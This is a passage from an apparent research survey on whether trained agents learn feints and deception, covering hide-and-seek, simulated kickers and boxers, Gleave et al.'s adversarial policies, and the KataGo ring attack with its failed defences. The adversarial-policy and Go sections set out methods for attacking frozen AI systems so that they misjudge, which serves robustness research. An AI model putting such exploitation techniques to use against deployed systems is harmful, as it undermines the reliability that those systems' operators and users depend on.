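The experiment leaves open whether secrecy helped hiders in the original arena, where they could start and build in many places. If it did, it would have been by making seekers waste moves looking in the wrong direction. To measure this, researchers could train seekers that always receive the hiders' positions, then compare the hiders' scores at each stage with their scores against ordinary seekers. A gap would probably appear in the running stage, when a seeker has to guess where a hider went, and shrink as shelters became secure.

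Concealment in the strict sense is therefore possible in hide-and-seek, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's post isolates it. Nobody has reported a hider that pretended to go one way or built a shelter and left it empty, or a seeker that faked an approach. The evidence for tool use is grade 3, but the evidence for misleading an opponent doesn't reach grade 1 because there is no reported act to grade. The paper does not claim that the agents misled each other.

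The agents may still have misled their opponents. The researchers identified strategies by tracking objects, so their measurements would have missed a feint that moves no objects, such as a hider doubling back behind a wall. They might have seen one on video, but they were looking for tool use.

### A game that would reward a false belief

Under the game's rules, hiders have little reason to learn to build decoy shelters. Boxes are limited, and any box used in a decoy can't be used in the real shelter. If the real shelter keeps the hiders out of sight, they already get the maximum score of 144.

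The incentive changes if the seekers can break into any shelter given time. As an invented example, suppose the hiders have built two shelters and occupy one, and a seeker needs 60 moves to reach a shelter and climb in. If the seeker tries the occupied shelter first, the hiders stay hidden for 60 moves and are in view for 84, so they score −24. If it tries the empty one first, it needs another 60 moves to get into the second, and the hiders score 120 − 24 = 96.

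A seeker that can't tell which shelter the hiders are in guesses right half the time, and the hiders average 36 points. That is 60 more than they average against a seeker that knows. Misleading the seeker every time would gain them another 60. The first gain comes from concealment and the second from a false signal, such as a hider walking into the empty shelter in view of the frozen seekers and slipping out the back.

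The second gain would not last against seekers that keep learning, as in the feint game. At equilibrium, the hiders are back at 36. A trained hider could still earn more against seekers from another training run, or against people.

Even with several shelters, a false entry can work only if a closed shelter looks the same from outside whether or not anyone is in it. The seekers must also see part of the preparation, because they can't be fooled by an entry they didn't see. They need memory too, because the entry is over before they can move. The original seekers have a memory, but the object-counting result leaves some doubt about how well hide-and-seek trains it. An empty shelter with a ramp left beside it, as if by mistake, could fool even a seeker with no memory.

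Researchers could then train a probe on a seeker's memory to predict which shelter holds the hiders, which would help show what the seeker expected. If the probe was right about half the time after an unseen preparation but mostly wrong after a false entry, the entry had changed the seeker's expectation. Finally, researchers could replay the same games with the entry hidden from the seeker and compare the scores.

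In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a hider that sees only from its own viewpoint learns to avoid a pursuer among obstacles. The paper's experiments suggest that the hider learns to predict its own visibility, one ability an agent would need to time a false entry. In training, one variant received an extra 0.001 points for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in view. Like OpenAI's reward, this one depends on whether the hider is seen, not on what the seeker believes.

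Hidden plans matter more in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), where small wheeled robots play hide-and-seek in a simulation and in a real room. The hider privately follows one of several routes. The seeker knows the possible routes and has to infer the hider's route from partial observations, so a hider that switched routes partway could exploit that inference. The researchers instead wanted the seeker to behave in ways that lead the hider to reveal its route. In the simulation, the seeker is autonomous and a simulated human controls the hider.

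*A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) provides a fast simulator for training agents at scale in search games with partial observability. It runs up to 20 searchers, and the hiders can stay still, move at random or learn to evade. The searchers' main problem is finding the hider, so misdirection can help the hider more than in an arena where a locked box can keep seekers out.

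### Replaying the game in 2026

*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent paper to return to OpenAI's version of the game, put one hider and one seeker into a variant of the arena. Both were run by a pretrained model, so they already knew a great deal about the world. The agents saw only first-person video frames that a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and they acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and saved written lessons for the next round.

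Hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50 games. In one game a seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games to reach the same milestones, but they began with random weights, and *AgentGarten* cautions against reading the figures as a ratio of learning speed. A model pretrained on web text may also have read descriptions of OpenAI's well-known experiment and recalled some of these strategies rather than discovering them. It was similarly unclear whether AlphaStar had discovered its feints, since it had learned from human games.

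This variant gives a hider more room for secrecy than the original did. The hider prepares the arena and then hands control to the seeker, which never receives the hider's observations and must infer what happened from the arena. Even so, *AgentGarten* highlights three behaviours, which are moving a panel across an entrance, carrying a ramp to a wall and moving the ramp closer. The evidence is one run of several rounds, which the developers describe with selected games, so it is grade 2 for tool use. It includes no reported case of an agent misleading its opponent.

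Pretrained language models would be good candidates for the two-shelter game because their training text includes descriptions of decoys, so they could try one in their first game. Their written lessons could also provide evidence of a plan, which is the hardest thing to get from AlphaStar's replays. For example, a hider might write "leave the empty room closed so the seeker checks it first" before making the move.

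Outsiders can run part of the original experiment because OpenAI released the code that builds the arenas, several trained policies and a script for playing them, though it no longer updates the code. Retraining may be harder. In May 2024, a user of OpenAI's code page asked whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training. With the saved policies, researchers could run a modest test by blanking out everything the seekers observe during preparation in half of the games and leaving the other half unchanged. If the hiders score the same in both halves, the seekers were gaining nothing from watching the shelter go up, and any attempt to mislead them during preparation would have had no effect.

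## Faking and feinting by simulated and robotic bodies

In a penalty kick or a boxing match, both players see each other the whole time, so an agent can't win by staying out of sight, but it can hide what its body is about to do. OpenAI researchers reported this skill in simulated bodies two years before the hide-and-seek work. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained two-legged and four-legged bodies to compete one against one, and they described a penalty taker as fooling the goalkeeper. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Competitive Self Play*, lists "faking" among the physical skills the agents discovered.

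### The contests and the reward

The two-legged humanoid body has 17 motorized joints, and the four-legged ant body has 8. The policy controls the joints directly, so an agent has to learn to stand and walk before it can compete.

Bansal and colleagues set up four contests. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to goals on opposite sides. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to reach its goal and the other has to stop it and stay on its feet. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out with a goal 6 units wide, and the goalkeeper loses if it leaves the area within 3 units of the goal.

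The winner usually gains 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. A successful goalkeeper gets another 500 points if it touched the ball and 500 if it is still standing at the end, because the researchers found that these bonuses made defending look more realistic. The kicker gets no such bonuses.

An untrained humanoid almost never wins anything by accident. Training therefore starts with an easier reward for things like standing and moving forward, and shifts toward the result of the contest:

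r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R

Here s_t is the early reward at step t and R is the reward for the result. The bracket equals 1 at the last step, T, and 0 before it. The weight α_t falls steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Agents typically receive the early reward for only 10 to 15% of their training.

Early in training, the kicker earns reward for moving forward, being close to the ball and getting the ball close to the goal, and loses reward for effort. Quick steps from side to side earn little of this reward, so if training reinforced them for what they achieved, it was probably because they affected the result of the kick.

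Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the early reward throughout training. Those kickers learned to carry the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, and the goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. Agents that had switched to the contest reward alone clearly beat them.

The bodies learned without any recordings of people, so the kicker, unlike AlphaStar, had nobody to copy a feint from.

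### Older opponents

Each agent played against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. When the researchers used only the latest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. They compared four ranges of opponent versions in Sumo by having the agents trained with each range fight one another. The table gives the average share of bouts that each agent won against the other three.

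| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Latest fifth of all versions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Latest half | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| All versions since the start | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Bansal and colleagues suspect that very early versions of an opponent are poor practice for the humanoid because they fall over within a few steps, while an ant that moves at random in a small arena is still a decent opponent. Very early opponents would also be poor practice for faking, because a goalkeeper that can barely stand doesn't react to the kicker, so the kicker gains nothing by trying to fool it.

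According to OpenAI, some agents trained for a long time also learned to counter one opponent precisely and failed against new ones. A sidestep that sends one goalkeeper the wrong way might therefore not fool a goalkeeper from another training run. To counter this, the researchers trained several policies together and drew opponents from the whole group, which produced a stronger humanoid in Sumo. Other researchers later used these contests to train adversarial policies, agents that beat a fixed opponent by making it misjudge.

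### What the researchers saw

Bansal and colleagues write that the kicker "moves left and right quickly once close to the ball to fool the defender". They add that the goalkeeper learned to move in response to the kicker's motion, which is necessary for the trick to work.

They support this with a video but don't count how often the kicker did it, how often the goalkeeper went the wrong way, or how many goals followed, so the evidence is grade 2. The text of the blog post adds no example of faking.

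The same movement has explanations other than feinting. The researchers varied the ball's position, so the kicker had to adjust its feet before each kick, and a humanoid that learned to walk by trial and error may need quick steps to keep its balance.

The other case of fooling comes from Sumo, where in one training run an agent learned to charge and its opponent "tried to fool it" by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. This is a dodge, because it works even if the charging agent expects it, as long as that agent can't stop in time. Discover Magazine called it a "last-second deke", a hockey term for a feint, but it would be a feint only if the opponent had stood near the edge to invite the charge, and the researchers don't say that it did. This case is also grade 2, but weaker than the kicker.

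### What a bodily feint requires

A body gives away its next move because it has to prepare for it. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) studies games in which every action has a preparation and an execution, and players partly see each other's preparations and can still change plans. It opens with a story from tennis, in which Andre Agassi had learned to tell where Boris Becker would serve from where Becker put his tongue just before he tossed the ball.

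If Becker had known that Agassi was watching his tongue, he could have put it in the wrong place without affecting his serve. Agassi would soon have stopped looking at it, since rivals ignore signals that are so easy to fake. A kicker's hips and standing foot are harder to ignore, because they have to be in roughly the correct position for a shot to the left.

An example with invented numbers shows why a goalkeeper would react to posture. Suppose the goalkeeper takes 0.2 seconds to react and then accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared, while the ball takes 0.6 seconds to reach the goal line. Starting from rest, the goalkeeper covers 2t² metres in t seconds.

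| What the goalkeeper does | Distance toward the ball when it arrives |
|---|---|
| Waits to see the kick | 0.32 m |
| Reacts to a true posture 0.2 seconds before the kick | 0.72 m |
| Reacts to a false posture 0.2 seconds before the kick | −0.08 m |

In the last case, the goalkeeper moves the wrong way for 0.2 seconds, spends the remaining 0.4 seconds stopping and coming back, and is still 8 centimetres on the wrong side when the ball arrives. In general, a goalkeeper with acceleration a that goes the wrong way for h seconds and then has s seconds left ends up a·h·(h/2 + s) metres behind where it would have been if it had waited.

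Reacting early gains 40 centimetres when the posture is true and loses 40 when it is false. If distance were all that mattered, the goalkeeper should react early as long as more than half of the postures are true. The kicker, like the attacker in the feint game, can therefore fake some of the time without teaching the goalkeeper to wait.

A feint works only if the kicker can reverse the false movement quickly. A kicker that threw its whole body to the left would take about as long to recover as the goalkeeper, but a turn of the hips takes little time to undo. The goalkeeper's weight and reaction time must also force it to commit before it can be sure where the shot will go. It must also observe the kicker's posture and use it to predict the shot, since a goalkeeper that always waits for the kick can't be fooled by a fake.

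A simulated agent that reads its opponent's joints at every step has almost no reaction delay, but inertia alone can still make a feint work. With no delay, the goalkeeper in the example covers 0.72 metres if it waits for the kick, but only 0.16 metres if it goes the wrong way during the last 0.2 seconds before the kick.

Kick and Defend meets the condition about observation, because the goalkeeper receives the kicker's position and all its joint angles. The goalkeeper's network also has a memory, so it can detect a change of direction over several steps. It is less clear that the kicker lost little by moving as it did. Bansal and colleagues describe a body that moves left and right, which takes up the kicker's time as well as the goalkeeper's.

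### Copied and built-in feints

Most later work on simulated fighters starts from recordings of people, because a policy that controls each joint separately struggles to find a usable punch. The recordings make the movements look human, but they also make it hard again to tell whether the policy discovered a feint or copied it.

Won, Gopinath and Hodgins (2021), in *Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-player Competitive Sports*, trained simulated boxers and fencers first in basic skills and then in strategy for a whole bout. Liu and Peng (2024) write in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* that the recordings used in this work already included feints. If so, the feinting movements came from people, and competition could at most have taught the agents when to use them. Liu and Peng's remark is grade 1 evidence that the simulated athletes feinted.

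Liu and Peng argue that a feint needs deliberate planning and that existing learning methods don't model it effectively, so they built feints into their program. They divide a punch into reaching out, making contact and pulling back. The arm pulls back through much the same positions as it reached out, in reverse order, so the program can cut out the contact and smoothly join the two remaining parts into an unfinished punch that starts like a real one. The program chooses the real follow-up punch first, then looks for a fake that ends in a posture from which the boxer can throw it. For example, a fake that ends with the left foot forward won't work if the next punch needs the right foot there.

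In Liu and Peng's simulated boxing game, agents with these feints earned higher rewards under all four learning methods tested, with two players and with six. This comparison is grade 3 evidence. It shows that the extra moves helped, but a shortened punch could help by bringing the boxer closer or leaving it better balanced, even if the opponent ignored it. The study also can't show whether agents would discover feints on their own, because its designers supplied them. A test confirming that OpenAI's kicker misled the goalkeeper would count against Liu and Peng's claim that learning alone doesn't produce feints.

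An older method produced feints without learning from experience. In *Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games*, Wampler, Andersen and colleagues (2010) used game theory to generate controllers for animated fighters who act at the same time. Their program plans ahead and makes some choices at random, and they report that feints and misdirection resulted. These feints resemble those in the feint game, which come from solving the equations, not from a reward for fooling anyone. The evidence is the developers' description, so it is grade 2.

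Other simulated fighters have learned to defend. *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023) describes boxers that trained for about four and a half days against their own earlier versions. The researchers saved 110 versions, played 100 matches between every pair, and found that the boxers kept improving. They were surprised to see human-like "defense and dodge". The fighters in *MAAIP* (2023), which imitate recorded fights, dodge, block and look for openings. When the researchers added a reward for protecting the head and body, the fighters blocked more often.

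Dodging and blocking are reactions to the opponent, and neither suggests a false plan. But because a fighter dodges in response to an attack, an opponent could learn to provoke a dodge with a fake punch. The 110 saved boxers would be well suited to testing this, because researchers could check whether later versions throw more punches that stop short and whether earlier versions dodge them.

*VirtualFencer* (2025) extracts strategies from videos of human sabre bouts and uses them to generate new bouts. One of these strategies is to provoke the opponent and pull away, which is a feint in human fencing. The generated fencer copied this move from people rather than learning it by winning.

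In racket sports, a player can feint by starting the swing for one shot and playing another. *Strategy and Skill Learning for Physics-based Table Tennis Animation* (2024) trains simulated players to switch quickly between stroke skills and to choose among them according to the opponent. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) also separates strategy from control of the body, for humanoid table tennis. This separation could make disguise harder to learn. If every stroke begins with its own backswing, the player can choose an unexpected stroke but can't hide the choice once the swing begins. A disguised shot needs two strokes that begin alike, or a change of stroke mid-swing.

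### Robots that box and play football

In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to box. They recorded professional boxers and mirrored the movements left to right, giving about 30 minutes of motion. A network then compressed these movements into 32 numbers, and the boxing policy chose among movements by setting those numbers instead of controlling 29 joints directly. The policy practised first against an opponent that stood still and then against learning opponents. The training kept an average of past strategies, an approach related to fictitious play.

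The robot earns reward for hitting, approaching and facing its opponent. Another term, with a fifth of the total weight, rewards it for moving like the recorded boxers. If those boxers sometimes threw fake punches, this term would encourage the robot to copy the fakes, just as the penalty for departing from human play could have preserved copied feints in AlphaStar.

Yin and colleagues report no feint. They checked images from the simulation for slips (dodges), counters and footwork. The trained boxer landed 68.5% of its attempted punches. A fake punch doesn't land, so if the count includes fakes, they made up less than a third of the attempts. The boxer beat an agent trained by plain self-play in 76% of bouts, but a bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, so better balance would explain many of the wins.

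A robot's observations limit how it can be fooled. Each simulated boxer receives the position of the opponent's torso relative to its own fists, and of the opponent's fists relative to its own torso, so it would not notice a dropped shoulder that moves neither fist.

Yin and colleagues put two real robots in a room with motion-capture cameras, which tracked each robot's position using markers on its pelvis. They explain how a robot uses these positions to find its target but mention no markers on the fists. If the robots had no other information about the opponent's fists, a fake punch could not have misled them.

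*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) also has two G1 robots box. A hit to the head or torso reduces the opponent's hit points, and the robot with more left at the end wins. The reward terms, adapted from Won and colleagues, cover behaviors such as facing the opponent and avoiding self-collisions. A fake punch would be rewarded only through the punch that follows it.

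DeepMind trained simulated humanoids and small real robots to play football, but neither project is evidence of a learned feint. The humanoids learned basic movements from motion capture before they learned to play in teams, and the results that drew attention were passing and cooperation. *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning*, by Haarnoja and colleagues, describes the real robots, which trained in simulation without recordings of people and then played one against one. They learned to anticipate the ball and block shots, which requires reading the play but doesn't mislead the opponent.

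### Hiding the movement from the opponent

Bansal and colleagues released their arenas and trained policies, so outsiders could run a grade 4 test on the kicker, which they can't do with AlphaStar.

The researchers would run the game repeatedly from saved positions near the ball to find those from which the kicker usually moves one way and shoots the other. They would then change only what the opponent sees, as in the test with the hidden StarCraft II squad. While the kicker steps sideways, the goalkeeper would receive false readings from a recording of a kicker that walks straight up to the ball.

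If the steps are a feint, the goalkeeper should save more penalties when it can't see them. If they only line up the kick, hiding them should make no difference or deprive the goalkeeper of a useful clue. The researchers have to select the positions first because true movements help the goalkeeper, so a test that mixed true and false ones could show no effect. Bansal and colleagues used 800 games for most of their comparisons. With 800 games in each condition and about half the penalties scored, chance alone typically produces a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the conditions.

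A goalkeeper might play badly simply because its readings are strange. Bansal and colleagues replaced all of a Sumo agent's readings of its opponent with zeros and pushed it with simulated wind. In the lightest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. But the Sumo agent only had to keep its balance, while a goalkeeper has to act on what it sees. The researchers could test whether the replacement itself does harm by replacing the readings in the same way during penalties without any sideways steps, and checking whether the goalkeeper saves fewer of them than it does with normal readings.

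The same test would work on real robots that get their opponent's position from cameras and a computer. The researchers could change the data one robot receives about the other without touching either robot. The test would take far longer than in simulation, because the robots would have to box every bout in real time.

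## Agents that win by making a trained opponent misjudge

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at Berkeley (2019) trained new agents to play the same contests against the humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had released. Some of the new agents won most of their games without ever standing up. To explain these wins, the researchers ran a test that hid one player's movements from the other. Nobody has yet run such a test by hiding the kicker's steps from the goalkeeper.

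### Training against a frozen opponent

The new agent is called the adversary and the fixed agent it trains against is the victim. Because the victim no longer learns, the adversary can treat it as part of the surroundings, like friction:

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v ~ π_v(· | s)

The victim sampled its actions from a frozen policy, so the adversary could treat it as part of the environment and faced a single-player problem. The solution to that problem is the best reply to this one opponent, an extreme form of exploitative play. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its weights. It received a reward only at the end of the contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

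Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starts, kept the best one and measured its win rate over 1,000 games.

In You Shall Not Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games and the adversary won 86%. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner toppled over without being touched. The adversary also never stood up as goalkeeper in Kick and Defend, but that result is less impressive because the kicker often failed without help. Goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of games, while similar blockers won less than 1% in You Shall Not Pass.

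In Sumo, where an agent loses as soon as it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did much worse when the agents were four-legged ants instead of humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to disrupt when the adversary controls more of the victim's observations (24 numbers for a humanoid's joints, 15 for an ant's). But an ant is also harder to knock over, and comparing only two bodies can't separate these explanations.

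### The masking experiment

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues "masked" it. They kept its weights but replaced the blocker's real position in its input with a fixed reading, typical of an opponent at the start of a game. The table shows the share of games the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
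| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Against an ordinary blocker, the runner did worse when it couldn't see, as one would expect. Against the adversary, it won 99% of games.

A runner that couldn't see the adversary would have tripped over it more often if the adversary had won by getting in the way, and would still have fallen if it simply had poor balance. The mask changed only the runner's reading of the adversary's body, so the runner's response to that reading caused its defeats. This is grade 4 evidence, which nobody has for a feint by AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or the penalty kicker. A false reading does alter play by itself, but it made the runner do worse against the ordinary blocker, so it can't explain the improvement against the adversary.

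The mask replaces everything the runner observes about its opponent's body, so the experiment can't identify which part of the posture makes the runner play worse. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other contests. In Kick and Defend they attacked the kicker, so the experiment doesn't show whether the kicker's sidesteps fool a goalkeeper.

The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity that ordinary opponents produce. The adversary pushed the runner's network further from normal activity than an opponent moving at random did. The runner easily beat the random and motionless blockers, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make it fall. The adversary's training had found a particular kind of unfamiliar sight that did.

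Extra information never hurts an ideal player, because the player can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner's network can't do this, because every input feeds into the movement of its joints.

### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10%. But the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, trained against both, kept more of that skill, though the ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it, about ten points more than before.

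This is a known drawback of exploitative play. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, propose limiting it by training the agent against a model of the opponent that fits the games seen so far but stays close to a varied group of other policies. They tested the method on simulated bodies in which two opposing agents share control of the joints.

When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the two retrained runners, new adversaries beat both at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. These adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. Tripping doesn't depend on the runner misjudging its opponent, so the retraining may have stopped the confusing postures from working and left only a cruder method.

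### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids were far below human ability, and a stronger player might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see every stone, so an opponent can misjudge only how good the position is or what will happen next.

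KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human with a search of 4,096 visits per move. They could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. Their adversary learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

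The first adversary made KataGo stop too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo was trained with, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. (Human players usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, so the trick depends on the letter of the rules.)

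This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The ban did not make KataGo stronger in general, since the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one. This is also grade 4 evidence, but here the researchers blocked the opponent's response, whereas in the masking experiment they changed what the opponent saw. The adversary also could not exploit KataGo when it searched with 32 or more visits.

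### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the restricted KataGo and obtained a second, much stronger adversary, trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. Against KataGo without the ban on passing, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human with a few months' experience could probably save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it first.

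A Go player can't play without seeing the board, so Wang and colleagues needed a control other than masking. They took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, while keeping the state of every group and the best next move essentially the same. Many versions of KataGo judged the original and altered positions very differently, so the ring shape causes the misjudgment. This doesn't quite reach grade 4, because the researchers compared evaluations of the positions and did not play games out from both. The win counts are grade 3, with unusually good evidence about the mechanism.

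People can also carry out the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as surrounding the program "while distracting it elsewhere", which would make the attack partly a feint. But Wang and colleagues say the moves elsewhere are meant to hold enough of the board that capturing the ring wins the game. They do suspect that the adversary's habit of playing near the edges also helps, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it ignores later moves there. The claim of distraction is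 grade 1.

### Defences that failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, according to the research's companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original ring attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a modified ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

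Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first was the one Wu used in later versions of KataGo. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training each new KataGo against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings.

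| Defender | Wins by a new ring attacker at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo with further ring training, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker needed more compute than the transformer it attacked only because the transformer's training was short. Another adversary exploited a different error, inducing the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against more search.

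Each defence worked against the attack it had trained on and took little compute. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already faced. A fresh attacker using a new form of ring still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. The variations are minor to a human, and an amateur could stop any of them nearly every time.

With the convolutional network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues point to self-play. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither builds the encirclement that would punish the error, so training never corrects it. They suggest that training on enough different attacks might remove this weakness, but in their nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. Methods that find weaknesses with less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025)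 describes one, MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, with no need to train an adversary.

### Is an induced mistake a feint?

The case for calling these tactics feints is that the adversary behaves as it does because of how its opponent interprets the behaviour. Lying on the ground does nothing to stop a runner, and the masking experiment shows that the posture works only when the runner sees it. The Go adversary chooses its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, which brings it closer to model-based misleading play than the other agents discussed so far, although it does not predict how KataGo rates the position. Pelrine deliberately built the ring because he had learned that the program would overlook the danger.

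But a humanoid sprawled on the floor isn't feinting, because it doesn't suggest any plan to its opponent. The ring attack looks more like a feint, because the small group invites KataGo to surround it. Yet in one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, he had arranged the stones so that completing the ring was the best move, and KataGo was right to play it. Its mistake came later, when it left the ring undefended while Pelrine encircled it in full view. The most similar earlier case is the Dota 2 duelling bot's bait, which was also in plain view.

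KataGo's predictions could help settle whether it misjudges the adversary's plan or only the position. Besides choosing moves, its network predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point. Its developer added these outputs to speed up training, but researchers could also read them during ring attacks. If the network predicts the encircling moves and still assigns the ring to KataGo, the error concerns the position. If it keeps predicting that the adversary will play elsewhere, the attack has something in common with a feint.

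The tactics also depend heavily on the opponent. The ring adversary loses to amateurs, and on a public server it ranked as a novice. Against two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. This doesn't by itself rule it out as misdirection, because MaNa's raid on AlphaStar also depended on an opponent that sent its whole army home every time. But a decoy squad can fool a skilled defender who has good reason to think the threat is real. The ring fools programs that beat every professional, even though a beginner can see that the stones are in danger.

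## Small games in which misdirection was measured

In Go and simulated wrestling, researchers saw an agent win and then looked for the misjudgment behind the win. Some games are simple enough that researchers can start from the rules and work out how much an agent gains by keeping its opponent guessing.

### A team, an adversary and a secret target

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, designed a game called physical deception. A team of N agents moves around a flat simulated world with N landmarks and knows which one is the target. A lone adversary also tries to reach the target, but has to infer which landmark it is from the team's movements.

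Lowe and colleagues describe the rewards in words. With d for distance, they amount to roughly this:

team: d(adversary, target) − d(nearest teammate, target)

adversary: −d(adversary, target)

Only the teammate nearest the target counts, so the others can stand anywhere without penalty. With two landmarks, the team does best if one agent goes to the target and the other to the false landmark. The adversary then sees nearly the same arrangement of agents whichever landmark is real.

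Whether the team learned this depended on the training method. Lowe and colleagues compared two methods that use a value function, called a critic. In the older method, DDPG, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations and actions. In their own method, MADDPG, each critic also receives the other agents' observations and actions, much like the omniscient critic in hide-and-seek. This probably matters because a teammate on the false landmark affects the reward only through what the adversary does next, and a critic that receives the adversary's actions can learn that connection.

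The table shows how often a teammate and the adversary came close to the target, in percent. The researchers trained from ten random starts.

| Team's method | Adversary's method | Team, 2 landmarks | Adversary, 2 landmarks | Team, 4 landmarks | Adversary, 4 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4 | 39.2 | 81.5 | 28.3 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 19.8 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9 | 59.0 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
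| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7 | 38.6 | 18.4 | 35.8 |

An adversary that walked to a random landmark would reach the target 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. The MADDPG adversary did better than this against the DDPG team in both cases, so it was probably learning something from the team's movements. In a game that Lowe and colleagues illustrate, one DDPG agent heads straight for the target with the adversary behind it, while the other wanders off. Against the MADDPG team, the MADDPG adversary reached the target only 39.2% of the time with two landmarks and 28.3% with four.

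A success rate below 50% might suggest that the team actively misled the adversary, but there is a simpler explanation. Let D be the distance between two landmarks and p the probability that the adversary assigns to the first. If it stands between them, x away from the first, its expected distance from the target is

p·x + (1 − p)(D − x)

When p = 1/2, this equals D/2 wherever the adversary stands. An uninformed adversary therefore loses nothing by staying between the landmarks, too far from either to count as a success.

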